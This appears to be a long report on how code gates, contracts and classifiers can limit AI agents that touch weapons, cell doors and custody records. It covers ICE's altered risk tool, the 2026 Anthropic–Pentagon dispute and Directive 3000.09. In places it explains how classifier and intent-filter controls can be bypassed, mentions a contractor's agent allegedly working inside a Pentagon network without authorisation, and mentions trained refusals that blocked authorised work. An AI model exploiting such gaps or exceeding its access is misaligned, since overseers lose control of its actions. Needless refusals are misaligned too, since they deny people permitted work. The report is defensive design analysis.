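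After ICE's change, the tool could not recommend release, whatever the facts about a person. The ban on `zone_edit` at the invented base similarly removed an option.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect. The share of decisions that ended in release fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations almost as often as before, although a recommendation to detain is weaker evidence about the person when the tool cannot recommend release. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

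This is the best evidence that the code changed what people decided, because the population that ICE arrests is unlikely to change much overnight. But it may overstate the effect of removing one word. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, a statement from the plaintiffs' side of a later lawsuit, describes a second change in mid-2017 that put long-standing residents in the high-risk category. Officers had also begun to depart from release recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE edited the tool and made their new practice the default.

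### Velesaca v. Decker

The effect was most visible in New York, where two civil rights organisations sued ICE in February 2020, alleging that its New York office had adopted an unannounced policy of detaining almost everyone it arrested. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020), includes figures that Hausman calculated for the plaintiffs from ICE's data.

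| Outcome in the New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 16% | Under 2% |
| Everyone: given bond | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Low danger and low flight risk: released | 40% | 3% |
| Low danger and low flight risk: given bond | 7% | 1% |
| Low danger and low flight risk: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

The last three rows are the most informative because they cover only people whom ICE's own tool had rated low risk. In the second period, ICE detained 310 of these 322 people without bond.

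ICE denied having such a policy. It argued that a supervisor made each final decision after using the tool, and called this the hallmark of an individual decision. It also pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with convictions or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were failing to appear at hearings. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not claimed that either figure changed abruptly around 2017, so neither could explain an abrupt fall in releases. He concluded that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed, and barred the office from applying stricter standards than it had used before June 2017.

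A supervisor signed every file, but The Intercept (2020) reported that the New York office had departed from the tool's recommendation in less than 1% of cases since 2017. Supervisors may have deferred to the tool, or the same instructions from above may have shaped both the tool and the supervisors' decisions.

Later events favour the second explanation for New York. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, a history of the case, records that ICE appealed and then withdrew the appeal in October 2020. That December the plaintiffs returned to court, saying an ICE official had revealed that the office was still using the altered tool. The two sides settled in 2022, and The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* announced that everyone the office arrested would get an individual decision.

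In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office had released 0.8% of people and given bond to 0.4%, rates even lower than before the settlement, Newsday reported. He ordered ICE to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the court's monitoring by a day for each day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

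Hausman's national estimate and the New York figures together suggest that the code had a substantial effect, but that an office determined to detain people could do so without it. The share of people released without bond fell by about nine-tenths in New York, compared with half in Hausman's study. Restoring the word "release" to the tool would probably have helped some people, but it would not have been enough in the New York office, where court orders were not enough either.

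### The tool today

ICE was still using the tool in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when the department's Inspector General audited it. HSToday reported that ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended for detention, or about 3%. In a sample of 266 of those releases, officers and supervisors had not adequately justified 190. No office had overseen the process since January 2017. The Inspector General recommended a formal policy on using the tool and documenting decisions, and has since closed that recommendation.

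The 3% figure cannot be used to measure deference to the tool, because detention is mandatory for many of these people. The audit does show that, under the written-reason rule, releasing a person against the tool's recommendation leaves a file that an auditor can fault, while following a poor recommendation to detain requires no written reason.

The latest scoring change that Evans and Koulish could document was in 2017, so the published rules don't establish whether the tool can recommend release in 2026. The tool may also matter less now, because in July 2025 ICE told its staff to treat people who had entered without inspection as ineligible for bond hearings, however long ago they came. Where ICE applies that reading of the law, the tool's recommendations have little effect on who is detained. Federal courts have disagreed about whether the law allows this.

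The lawsuit and the studies describe a points table, not an AI agent. ICE does use machine learning for a related decision. The department's public inventory of AI uses has listed a model called the Hurricane Score, which estimates how likely people in ICE's monitoring programme are to abscond. It would be technically simple to connect an agent to such systems, for example to fill in an assessment from a case file. The agent could then affect whether someone is detained, even if it never sent a command to a door.

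### How an electronic jail door works

In many modern jails, an officer in a control room operates the doors from a touchscreen that shows a plan of the building. When the officer selects a door and presses "unlock", the screen's software sends a request to a *programmable logic controller*, a small industrial computer built to run one program reliably for years. Many times a second, the controller reads its inputs, applies its rules and sets its outputs. The inputs include the officer's request and signals from switches that detect whether the door is shut and the bolt is in place. An output controls power to the motor or magnet that moves the bolt. The switches then detect the new position, and the door changes colour on the screen.

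The controller's rules include interlocks. For an entrance with two doors, A and B, the rule might be

unlock A = (request for A) AND (B is shut) AND (B is locked)

An officer who presses the button for A while B is open gets no result, whatever the reason for the request.

Most systems also have a group release, which opens all the cells in a wing with one command. If an officer needs three seconds to select and open each cell, opening 60 cells one at a time would take three minutes, which is too long if the wing is filling with smoke.

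On 13 June 2013, all the cell doors in a maximum-security wing of a Miami-Dade County jail, the Turner Guilford Knight Correctional Center, opened at once. Several prisoners went after another man, who was injured when he jumped from an upper level to escape them. Kim Zetter reported in Wired that August that the wing's doors had opened together once before, within the previous two months. Officials suggested a computer fault, but surveillance video raised the possibility that someone had used the group release deliberately, because some prisoners seemed ready for it. Reports at the time did not establish the cause.

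The two explanations call for different precautions. If a person used the group release, the controller carried out the command, and requiring a second officer to confirm it outside an emergency could have prevented the opening. If the controller or its software was at fault, a check on the officer's command would have made no difference, because there may have been no command. Only a safeguard downstream of the fault, such as a separate circuit that limits how many doors can open together, could have kept the doors shut. A gate on an AI agent's calls would not stop an opening caused by such a fault either.

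### Why no single default is safe

For most weapons, a gate that blocks a call leaves everyone as safe as before, except in urgent defensive cases when waiting is dangerous. A cell door has no comparable safe default, because it can endanger people whether it opens or stays locked. In Miami, the danger came from doors that opened. In March 2023, 40 migrants died in a fire at a government detention centre in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and video showed guards walking away without opening the cell.

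Lock makers call a lock "fail-safe" if it opens when the power fails and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. If a software gate that fails closed is paired with a fail-secure lock, people stay locked in when either one fails. An engineer who assumes "safe" and "secure" both just mean "good" could choose the wrong combination.

A simple calculation shows why the right choice depends on the wing. Let *p* be the probability that a fire alarm is real, *F* the harm of leaving people locked in during a real fire, and *O* the harm of opening the doors when there is none. Opening is better if

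*pF* > (1 − *p*)*O*, which means *p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

If leaving people in a fire is 50 times as bad as opening the doors needlessly, the doors should open whenever the alarm has more than about a 2% chance of being real. In a wing that holds violent rivals, a needless opening is much worse. If leaving people in a fire is only four times as bad as that, the threshold rises to 20%. These numbers are invented, and staff usually have better options than opening every door or none, such as emptying one corridor at a time. But a designer who picks a single default for all wings is in effect assuming that a needless opening is equally bad in each.

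The invented base used one tool, `set_lock`, to both lock and unlock doors. A jail should separate these two actions, and should also handle extending someone's custody and responding to emergencies separately.

| Action | What the gate should require from an agent | If the gate breaks or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock one cell | Approval for that door, and a check on who else is in the corridor | The door stays locked, and staff can use a key |
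| Lock one cell | Approval, no fire alarm, nobody in the doorway | Staff lock it by hand |
| Extend custody | A new decision, with reasons, by someone with the legal power to make it | The old time limit stands, and an alert goes to a named person |
| Open a wing in a fire | Nothing, because the agent has no part in it | Staff use the panel or keys, on a path that does not pass through the gate |

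Locking has the weakest default in the table. If a guard is facing a violent prisoner through an open door, a refusal from the software gate could get the guard hurt, and the guard may not be able to walk to the door with a key. The guard needs a lock button on the control panel that works without the software gate. The agent's call can then fail without much danger, because nobody is relying on it.

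Custody can run too long without any tool call for a gate to check. If a prisoner's time is up and nobody sends an unlock command, the prisoner stays in the cell, because a gate can block actions but can't start them. In February 2021 the Arizona radio station KJZZ reported that software at the state's prison department could not calculate release credits under a law passed in 2019. Employees said this was keeping hundreds of people in prison too long, while the department said staff were doing the calculations by hand. A hard-coded timer could help by checking that every cell's occupant has a valid custody order and alerting a person, and then a court or a lawyer, when an order has run out.

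### Records that lead to a cell

Suppose the guardhouse on the invented base keeps a custody database, and the agent has a tool to update it. A man in cell 14 is due for release at noon. At 10:00 the agent misreads an email and makes this call:

`record_update(person="P-07", field="hold_until", value="next Friday")`

At noon the guard checks the database and leaves the door locked. No door command was sent, so the gate's rules for `set_lock` never applied. The record kept the door locked because the guard acted on it. A flag that marks someone as dangerous, a warrant entered under the wrong name or a transfer order can have the same effect, sometimes weeks later in another city.

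A single field can change the result in ICE's tool. Under the 2015 rules, a record of gang affiliation was worth 9 points, enough by itself for a high danger level and a recommendation of detention without bond. The check for mandatory detention uses the removal charges an officer has entered, regardless of the convictions in the file, so a mistaken charge can deny a person bond. If nobody records a serious illness, the tool can't take it into account as a special vulnerability.

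A gate can cover these calls if its designers classify tools by their effects. They would list every field that can start, lengthen or worsen someone's confinement, and treat a change to any of them like a command to lock a door. The agent could propose a change, with the document it relies on, and a person would approve that exact value. A jail could test every tool that writes to the database, as Kekatos and colleagues did with casualty records. Testers would use each tool to try to keep a test prisoner past the release date.

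Entries in custody records are harder to gate than door commands because the records pass between police, courts, prisons and immigration agencies, each with its own software, while door commands go to one controller. A sensor can also confirm a door's position, but not that someone belongs to a gang, so the approver has to judge the evidence, and the software should show it beside the proposed entry.

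A correction also has to reach every copy of a record. A gate can stop a wrong warrant from being entered, but once other agencies have copied the warrant, deleting the original doesn't protect the person from arrest. An expiry date on each flag would limit the harm, but staff would have more renewals to review.

### What EU law requires

Two sets of European Union rules are relevant to such software. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, and data protection law limits automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

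The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help authorities assess the security or irregular migration risk posed by someone entering the EU, and some systems that help police assess whether a person will offend. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. The agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

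ICE's procedure would meet part of this standard, since its supervisors could override the tool. It would have trouble meeting the requirement for correct interpretation, because a "flight risk" label that mostly reflects a date of entry is easy to misread.

But the Act might not cover a tool like ICE's. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A points table seems to fit that exclusion. A hard-coded gate seems to fit it too, but that matters less because the agent behind the gate would still be an AI system. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would probably not apply to a system used in a guardhouse on an army base.

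Cell doors are not on the high-risk list either. An agent that only operated locks in a civilian prison could therefore fall outside the strictest duties, unless it counted as a safety component of a regulated product such as machinery. This is odd, because the same agent would be high-risk if it merely advised on whether someone was likely to abscond.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for the listed uses, including migration and policing, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A ban on AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits has applied since February 2025.

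The older data protection rules already apply. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A separate directive forbids police and criminal justice authorities from making such decisions when they harm the person. Both allow exceptions authorised by law, with safeguards. Under the police directive, these must include at least the right to have a human intervene. EU asylum law allows authorities to detain an applicant only when necessary and after assessing the individual case.

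ICE's procedure would pass easily if any human signature meant that a decision was not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally decides. The case concerned loans, and no ruling has settled how far the reasoning extends to detention. If a European court did extend it, a record like that of the New York office, which departed from the tool in less than 1% of cases, would be strong evidence that the software had made the decision.

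## The Pentagon's AI contracts of 2026 and the limits the companies set

The operator of a weapon or a jail normally writes the rules its gates enforce. In 2026 two companies that supply AI models to the US military also tried to limit what the military could do with them. Anthropic prohibited two uses, and the military cancelled its contracts. OpenAI reached an agreement that it considers stricter than Anthropic's. Neither company controlled a gate in front of a weapon, so they had to apply their limits through contracts, the model itself, or checks on the model's inputs and outputs.

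### Two prohibited uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, got a dedicated version. Anthropic's terms for this version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out this undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

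In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that a similar clause be added to every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would either designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label for national security threats that is normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

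Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them six months. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notices arrived on 4 March, under two procurement laws. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

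### What each side argues

The department's main argument is that elected leaders and the people they appoint decide how the military fights, within limits set by law, and that a supplier has no right to add further limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Michael also objected on practical grounds, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Still, calling a supplier is a poor way to get authorisation while a missile is in the air. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

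By November his complaint had broadened. In a television interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account, he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two prohibitions in the court record. He may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter than the ones the department had.

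Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He wrote to Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also argued that AI enables surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, so a use could be lawful and still be an abuse.

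A lawful strike with an unreliable tool can still kill the wrong people, so the department's appeal to lawful use doesn't address the concern about reliability. Its better reply is that it tests its own weapons and can judge reliability for itself. On weapons, the two sides therefore disagree mainly about who decides when a model is reliable enough. They also disagree about whether the law is a sufficient limit on surveillance.

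### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. By August the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. Nor did anyone dispute that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box"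 model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation during an active war, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported the majority's reasoning that, because Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law applies to what a company does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals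 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of a US news report.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different laws and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Claude's use was also restricted in two ways. The customer promised to follow the usage policy, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the model itself was trained to refuse some requests. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped arrange suitable access.

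The majority's fear makes most sense for trained refusals, because in the middle of an operation a new model might refuse a request that nobody had thought to test. That risk is a good reason to put a limit in code that the operator can read, but it applies to every supplier of language models.

The September ruling allows the department to remove Claude and to keep contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

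On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They warned that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit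 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

### OpenAI's agreement as a set of controls

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day it published extracts from the agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI relies on four controls to uphold these red lines.

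The first is that the models run only in the cloud, on servers where OpenAI can operate its own checks. Anthropic handed over a finished model and couldn't run such checks or see the department's prompts. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, because a supplier that can see misuse can respond to it.

The second control is a "safety stack" that includes *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or forbidden. OpenAI runs and updates them itself. Classifiers are usually trained models, so they make mistakes and don't count as gates in the strict sense. They also work only on the text that reaches them. Suppose a program on the invented base prompts the model to pick which of three vehicles best fits a description, and the model returns "T-34". Ordinary code then sends a `payload_release` call for T-34. The classifier has processed the question and the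 answer, but not the call.

It's also unclear how strict the stack is. The department had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The request doesn't show what OpenAI delivered, and OpenAI denies supplying models with their "guardrails off". But OpenAI has full discretion over the stack, so it can loosen it as easily as tighten it.

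Third, OpenAI has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". They are not a human in the loop in the strict sense, because OpenAI says they help the government use the models and improve them over time, and mentions no power to approve individual calls. They could hardly review every call anyway. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, reached a million users in its first two months, according to *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026). If each user sent one request a day and a reviewer spent 20 seconds on each, reviewing a single day's requests would take about 5,600 hours. Classified traffic is presumably much lighter, but the staff could still review only a sample.

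The last control is the contract. It permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". As a rule in code, this would be

forbidden = (the system independently directs an autonomous weapon) AND (law, regulation or policy requires human control)

The clause forbids nothing when the condition in its second part is false. The department writes its own policy, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, so it controls part of that condition. OpenAI's red line on weapons has no such condition, and neither did Anthropic's prohibition.

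OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the condition on human control has no date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the point.

If the condition only repeats existing law and policy, the department gave up little by accepting it. That might explain why it signed with OpenAI and not Anthropic, though OpenAI says it doesn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

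On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added wording about surveillance but left the weapons clause unchanged. The new clause bars "intentionally" using the system to spy on people in the US, and a former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that this word was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the contract contained one of the restrictions OpenAI had described. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

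### What other companies accepted

The department made the same demand of other suppliers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that when OpenAI offered ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in early February, the department wanted it for "all lawful uses". OpenAI therefore could not add its own restrictions on that platform, so its later agreement for classified networks is the stricter of the two.

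Gizmodo reported that tools from Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were already on the platform. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and his January order required the "any lawful use" clause in all of their contracts. Both companies probably accepted it, but the contracts are hard to check. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The pages, many of them heavily redacted, cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. In September, The Intercept had one contract for OpenAI's classified deployment and was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

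### Does an autonomous weapon need a model on board?

OpenAI's boldest assurance is that its agreement cannot lead to fully autonomous weapons, because these "would require edge deployment", which means running the model on the weapon itself.

There is a sound engineering point behind this. A drone that depends on a distant server loses its guidance when an enemy jams the radio link, and steering needs many corrections a second. Delay matters even if the model only chooses the target. If *t* seconds pass between the camera image and the release, a target moving at speed *v* travels

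*d* = *vt*

If the delay is 2.5 seconds and the vehicle moves at 10 metres per second, *d* is 25 metres, the maximum distance the invented base allows between a target and the release point. With a faster vehicle, *d* would exceed that limit.

But buildings don't move, and a drone's autopilot can steer, so the model needs to send only one tool call, which can come from a data centre on another continent. Anduril's Lattice already lets programs send tasks to machines over a network. A weapon is autonomous if no person decides on the strike, wherever the computer is.

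A contractor's personal Claude agent allegedly worked for about two months inside an unclassified Pentagon network, where it could deploy software and create servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, which relays an investigation by Wired. The alleged access did not involve a weapon, and Accenture, the contractor's employer, says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit.

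The clearest counterexample is a rifle on a motorised mount that a developer who posts as STS 3D connected to OpenAI's own voice model, which runs on the company's servers. Videos that spread in January 2025 showed the rifle turning and firing on spoken orders. A person gave the orders, so this wasn't a fully autonomous weapon, but a program that described a camera's view could have taken that person's place while the model still ran on OpenAI's servers.

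A cloud-only rule makes some weapons impractical, such as drones that must work under jamming. It also lets OpenAI run its checks and withdraw the service. But it doesn't rule out autonomous weapons, so any assurance against them depends on the other controls.

### Checks before the model and enforcement afterwards

OpenAI cut off the rifle developer's access to its model. It told Futurism, a technology news site, that it had identified the violation and told him to stop before the site got in touch, but the rifle had already fired by then. He also still had the mount, the motors and the gun, and could connect them to another company's model or one that runs on his own computer. Similarly, OpenAI can terminate its agreement with the department if the department breaks it, which would prevent later uses but not the one that led to the termination.

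Eric Mann, a software engineer who used to work on defence AI, tried to put the limit earlier. Mann, in *From Defense AI Drift to Policy Enforcement*, describes Firebreak, a prototype he built in one day at a programming contest just after the designation. It is a separate program between the user and the model:

1. It intercepts each request and classifies the intent behind it.
2. It looks up that intent in a policy file that the supplier and the customer have negotiated.
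3. It passes the request on, passes it on with extra logging and a notice to lawyers, or blocks it and alerts people such as an inspector general.

Firebreak stops blocked requests before they reach the model. In Mann's seven demonstration cases, it allowed a translation from Farsi and blocked mass surveillance and autonomous targeting recommendations. Missile defence is approved in advance, so nobody has to phone a chief executive, which is a good answer to Michael's practical objection.

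The second and third steps can be fixed code. The first requires interpreting language, presumably with a model, since the contest required entrants to use Claude. Firebreak therefore checks what a request appears to be for, and Mann describes no check on what a device then does. The question about the three vehicles would probably pass as image analysis. A wrong label can also let a request through the gate. The Patriot system had reported the US Navy's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so a request to shoot it down would have counted as missile defence.

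Mann says neither side can change the policy alone, but he doesn't describe what would stop one from doing so. Whoever runs the server could normally replace the file. A real version could require digital signatures from both sides before loading a policy, much as the base's gate requires the duty officer's signature before a release.

### The supplier's limits and the operator's gate

| Limit | Who writes the rule | Who can change it | What it can check | What an outsider can verify |
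|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Anthropic, in negotiation with the department | Both, by agreement | Nothing, because Anthropic cannot see the prompts | The two prohibitions, through the court record, but not whether the department kept to them |
| OpenAI's agreement | Both for the contract, OpenAI for the classifiers | Both for the contract, OpenAI alone for the classifiers, the department for its own policy | Text that passes through OpenAI's servers | Published extracts and redacted documents |
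| Firebreak | Both, in negotiation | Both, if something enforces this | The apparent purpose of a request | The prototype's public code, but not necessarily the policy or logs of a real installation |
| Cutting off the rifle's developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Whatever misuse OpenAI notices | The misuse, because the developer posted videos, but not how OpenAI found it |

None of these limits checks the command that reaches the weapon, but the operator's gate on the invented base does. The gate has access to the exact target and point, the drone's state and the officer's approval. It applies whichever company's model sent the call, so a gate on `payload_release` would still work if the department replaced Claude with a model that has no restrictions.

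The supplier knows things the operator doesn't, especially about how its model fails. But it usually doesn't know what other software does with the model's answers, and it can lose the customer to a more accommodating rival. OpenAI had an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

The operator's weakness is that it can rewrite its own gate. ICE controlled the code of its risk assessment tool and edited it until the tool could no longer recommend release. A military that found its release zone inconvenient during a war could redraw it within hours, and secrecy would keep outsiders from finding out.

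A contract could combine the two. The supplier would require a gate in front of any weapon its model can reach, and the gate would accept a new rule only with a second signature from someone outside the chain of command, such as the department's inspector general. Calls within the rules would need no contact with the supplier, and no company could veto operations. The supplier would still have to trust the inspector general, because it couldn't itself examine the gate on a classified network. The department might also refuse, because it has objected to any limit beyond the law, regardless of who enforces it.

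Even if well enforced, the companies' prohibitions would not cover a common use of these models. Military Times reported that the Maven targeting system used Claude to rank targets in the war with Iran. Anthropic's terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but a system that ranks targets for a person to approve isn't autonomous in that sense, even if the person approves each one in 20 seconds. OpenAI's clause applies only when its system directs a weapon "independently", so it would probably not cover this use either.

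## Human control in US weapons rules and the Geneva talks

OpenAI's contract bars its system from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the restriction depends on what those rules require. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, and it allows some defensive weapons to fire without one.

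US rules on nuclear weapons are stricter. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 a conference in Geneva postponed deciding whether a future agreement should be binding.

### How the directive classifies a weapon

The directive distinguishes weapon systems mainly by who selects the target. Once activated, an *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* one is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

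A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and guide the missile, provided that an operator keeps control over the choice of targets to attack.

The directive also defines *operator-supervised* autonomous weapons, which an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage. These weapons have a human on the loop, and the directive counts them as autonomous.

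On the invented base, the duty officer has to approve the exact target of each `payload_release`, so the drone is semi-autonomous even when the AI agent found the vehicle and proposed the strike. If the staff deleted "duty officer" from the gate's rules, the drone would become autonomous with no other change. The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon made by modifying an ordinary one, unless an exemption applies, so the drone could need Pentagon approval after a one-line edit to the gate.

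The definition sets no minimum time for the operator's decision, so a weapon presumably stays semi-autonomous even if each approval takes 20 seconds.

The directive excludes some systems, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that locks cell doors. It also may not cover software that ranks targets for a human planner if the software has no connection to a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

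### What "appropriate" judgment requires

The directive's central rule, which covers both classes, is that designers must leave room for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling every shot.

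On that reading, a commander who switches a missile defence battery to automatic for an hour has exercised judgment in advance. But the phrase covers both an officer who studies every target and one who only activates a weapon in the morning, so an engineer can't derive a test from it. Many campaigners prefer the more demanding standard of "meaningful human control", but a programmer would still need a definition of "meaningful".

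Other duties in the directive are much closer to something code can check. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. As a rule, this would be

continue = (inside the intended area) AND (within the intended time)

with "stop or ask" as the result whenever either condition is false. The invented base's gate applies a similar rule to its release zone and hours. The directive also requires protection against tampering, data sources that staff can audit, and screens that make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

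Testing must be realistic and include opponents who adapt. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the military must test any further changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive also requires proof that a system's autonomy software can be reprogrammed rapidly. The last two requirements are hard to meet together for an AI agent, because a new model or updated tool can arrive in weeks and may behave differently in situations the earlier tests covered. A separate gate helps because staff can rerun the same tests on it whenever they replace the model.

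The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so it does not require that a weapon never hit the wrong target. It gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. In simplified form, the rule is

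senior review = (can operate autonomously) AND NOT (exempt use) AND NOT (covered by an earlier approval)

An earlier approval stops covering a weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. Three uses of autonomous weapons are exempt:

- operator-supervised defence of a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if the targets are equipment;
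- operator-supervised defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against equipment;
- non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would cover some kinds of jamming.

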